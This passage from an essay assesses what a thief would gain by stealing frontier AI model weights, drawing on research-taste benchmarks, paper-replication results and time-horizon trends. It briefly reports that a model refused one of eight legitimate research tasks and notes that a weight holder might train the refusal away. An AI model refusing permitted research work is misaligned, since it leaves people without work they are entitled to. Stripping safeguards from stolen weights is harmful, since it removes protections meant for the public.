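AI researchers use the word "taste" for the judgment of which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It resembles the judgment that American bomb designers spent years learning from senior colleagues. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part of this judgment that concerns experiments, using eight research tasks they wrote on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. They kept the details secret to keep solutions out of models' training data.

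Each attempt split the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, either a model or a human expert, described experiments in words and interpreted the results, but could not write or run code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip and was not told whether a person or a model had proposed them. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Because every Researcher had the same Coder, differences in the results should mostly reflect the choice of experiments, not programming skill.

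The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's compute multiplier is then

chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed

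to reach the same score. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, although the uncertainty range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The model refused one of the eight tasks, so its result covers only seven. Someone with the weights might be able to train the refusal away.

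Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict experimental results, the skill that had helped SmolLM3's developers notice their duplicate seeds. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the scores of earlier experiments in the same series, and asked them to predict each new score. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

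The models acquired this judgment without anyone having to put it into words. Training has therefore overcome at least part of the barrier that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, by black-boxing some research skill in a file that a computer can copy exactly.

### What the tasks left out

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, whereas every TasteVal experiment ran on one chip and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. Some of the hardest problems cannot occur at that scale, including the duplicate seeds, which required more than one chip. A model that is good at small experiments may also be good at large ones, but TasteVal cannot test whether it is.

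The tasks also came with a reliable score, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favored the experts, who had been able to see their scores. A more specific weakness was that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. The strongest experts first measured how much the results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

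None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either. The best ones mostly combined known methods, which is also much of what a rival trying to catch up would need to do.

Models seem to be weaker at choosing the problem, which was not part of the test. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad directions but were far behind in concrete approaches. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, where the task was to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers picked it about 77 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 about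 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Both tests measure agreement with people, so a good idea that nobody else had would score as a failure. The tests may also matter less for theft than for original research, because a rival following a leader can often see from the leader's products which problems were worth solving.

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern in November 2026. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimization tasks, and were improving on tasks that are hard to score. One of these hard-to-score tasks was designing new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on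 Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the staff rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

The gap also appears in ordinary office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research organization, tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

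### Reproducing a paper

A thief with a stolen training recipe has to make someone else's method work, which is more like reproducing a paper than making a discovery. PaperBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, tested this by having AI agents reproduce 20 machine learning papers without the original code. The best agent scored 21 percent.

Models have improved much since then, and some developers now train them specifically for this work. In August 2026 the company Inherent announced that its agent had beaten GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at replicating research papers. The agent used a base model of only 27 billion parameters, according to SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic* (2026), and Inherent had used reinforcement learning to improve the agent's choice of experiments. If a small model can learn this skill, a rival may not need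 to steal a large one to get it. But the rival would still need to know how to train the small model, which it could avoid by stealing a model that already has the skill.

### What the thief would gain

A thief's own researchers could use the copied model to plan experiments, find faults and adapt a recipe to different hardware. The best evidence that models help with frontier research comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main finding as progress twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the change.

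Anthropic achieved this with its own chips, code, data and staff, whereas a thief would have only the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the existing code, which its test tasks deliberately do not require. It therefore compares a model's performance with that of a new hire or a freelance contractor, not an experienced member of the team. Anthropic's staff can supply some of this missing context by giving the model the relevant code and the results of past experiments. A thief would have to steal those too, so the weights and the documents would be more useful together than separately.

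Anthropic evidently thinks that its rivals lack something important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Many of those developers already have capable models of their own, and Anthropic still expected the information to help them, though it may have been overcautious.

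Compute remains a limit because the multiplier applies only to experiments. Suppose the final run takes 100 units of compute and the experiments take 50, roughly the proportions in the SmolLM3 project. Dividing the compute for experiments by 2.3 cuts it to about 22 units, so the total falls from 150 to 122, or by about a fifth. A developer that uses most of its compute on experiments would see a larger cut but would still have to do the final run.

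The time saved could be more important. In the earlier example, a thief needed two months to make a stolen recipe work, and so saved ten months compared with inventing it independently. If those two months were spent entirely on experiments, a model with a multiplier of 2.3 would cut them to just under four weeks and raise the saving to about eleven months.

These figures compare the stolen model with human experts, but a thief who could lawfully use another good model would gain less from the theft. On the seven tasks that both models attempted, Opus 5.5 scored 2.25 and Fable 5.1 scored 1.68. If an open-weight model were as good as Fable 5.1, stealing Opus 5.5 would improve the thief's efficiency by only about a third.

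### What weights reveal about how they were made

Weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, as RAND noted. The sizes of the tables of weights show how many layers the model has, how wide they are and often how the developer divided the work among them. The architecture is useful to know, but it is only one part of a training recipe. Running the model can reveal a little more, such as the tools that Mavrin recovered from the behavior of gpt-oss.

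Most of the recipe is much harder to recover. Training starts from an initial set of weights, *w*₀, and changes them in a long series of updates, so the finished weights are

*w*ₙ = *w*₀ + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ

The stolen file contains only the total of the updates made during training. Many different series of updates could produce the same total, and each update depended on the data and settings in use at that moment. The file also contains no record of failed experiments, which a rival would want to avoid repeating.

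DeepSeek published R1's weights the day it released the model, but the ByteDance-led team still had to work out by experiment the details missing from DeepSeek's paper.

A thief could ask the copied model how its developer had trained it. The model could answer correctly only if its training data included that information or it could infer the answer. Developers may train models on some of their own code and documents, but the latest methods are often too new to be in the data. The answers might also be unreliable, like the long list of tools that gpt-oss-20b gave Mavrin. That model's behavior was a better guide than its description, as Polanyi thought was true of cyclists.

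### How quickly a copy falls behind

A copied model stays the same while its developer goes on improving the original. METR's usual measure of this progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that continues for a year, the horizon will grow by a factor of

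2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

A thief who copied a model with a 27-hour horizon and did not improve it would then be competing with models that could do tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The lead looks quite different on other measures. TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final results models reached within the 40 hours, regardless of speed, and these improved much more slowly.

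| Measure | Doubling time | Lead after six months | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Efficiency with experimental compute | 3.0 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| Final result on TasteVal's tasks | 14.6 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

An old copy would therefore seriously handicap a thief who was short of chips or in a hurry, but a thief with time and compute to spare could still get fairly good results from it.

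The tenfold figure also depends on the period chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these would produce leads of roughly 4, 7 and 17 times. The statistical method seems to matter less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent.

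A tenfold lead is also not always equally large. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. If it keeps rising this way for much longer tasks, a model that could do 270 hours of work would be far ahead of one limited to 27.

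In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such extrapolations exaggerate what models can do in practice. He compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If he is right, a stolen model would help a thief less at first but take longer to become outdated.

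A small trial measured more directly how much using an older model slows research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached after eight. METR had tested Opus 4.6 by February 2026 and Fable 5 was available by July, so less than a year of progress had nearly doubled the speed of the work. But the trial was a pilot with a single task, and the people with the older model still made progress.

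A thief could make up some of the difference by letting the copied model reason for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, equivalent to about 1.4 months of progress, and the work cost 53 percent more. The improvement could have been due to chance.

The thief could also train the copy further or use it to help develop a successor, but the original developer would be doing the same with newer models. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that developers also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones. A copy of a public model would therefore be behind from the start. Wildeford adds that these companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do. A thief with much less compute would probably fall further behind unless it could keep stealing newer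 weights or distill newer models. Falling behind matters less to someone who wants the model for one particular purpose, because the copy will still do whatever it could do when it was stolen.
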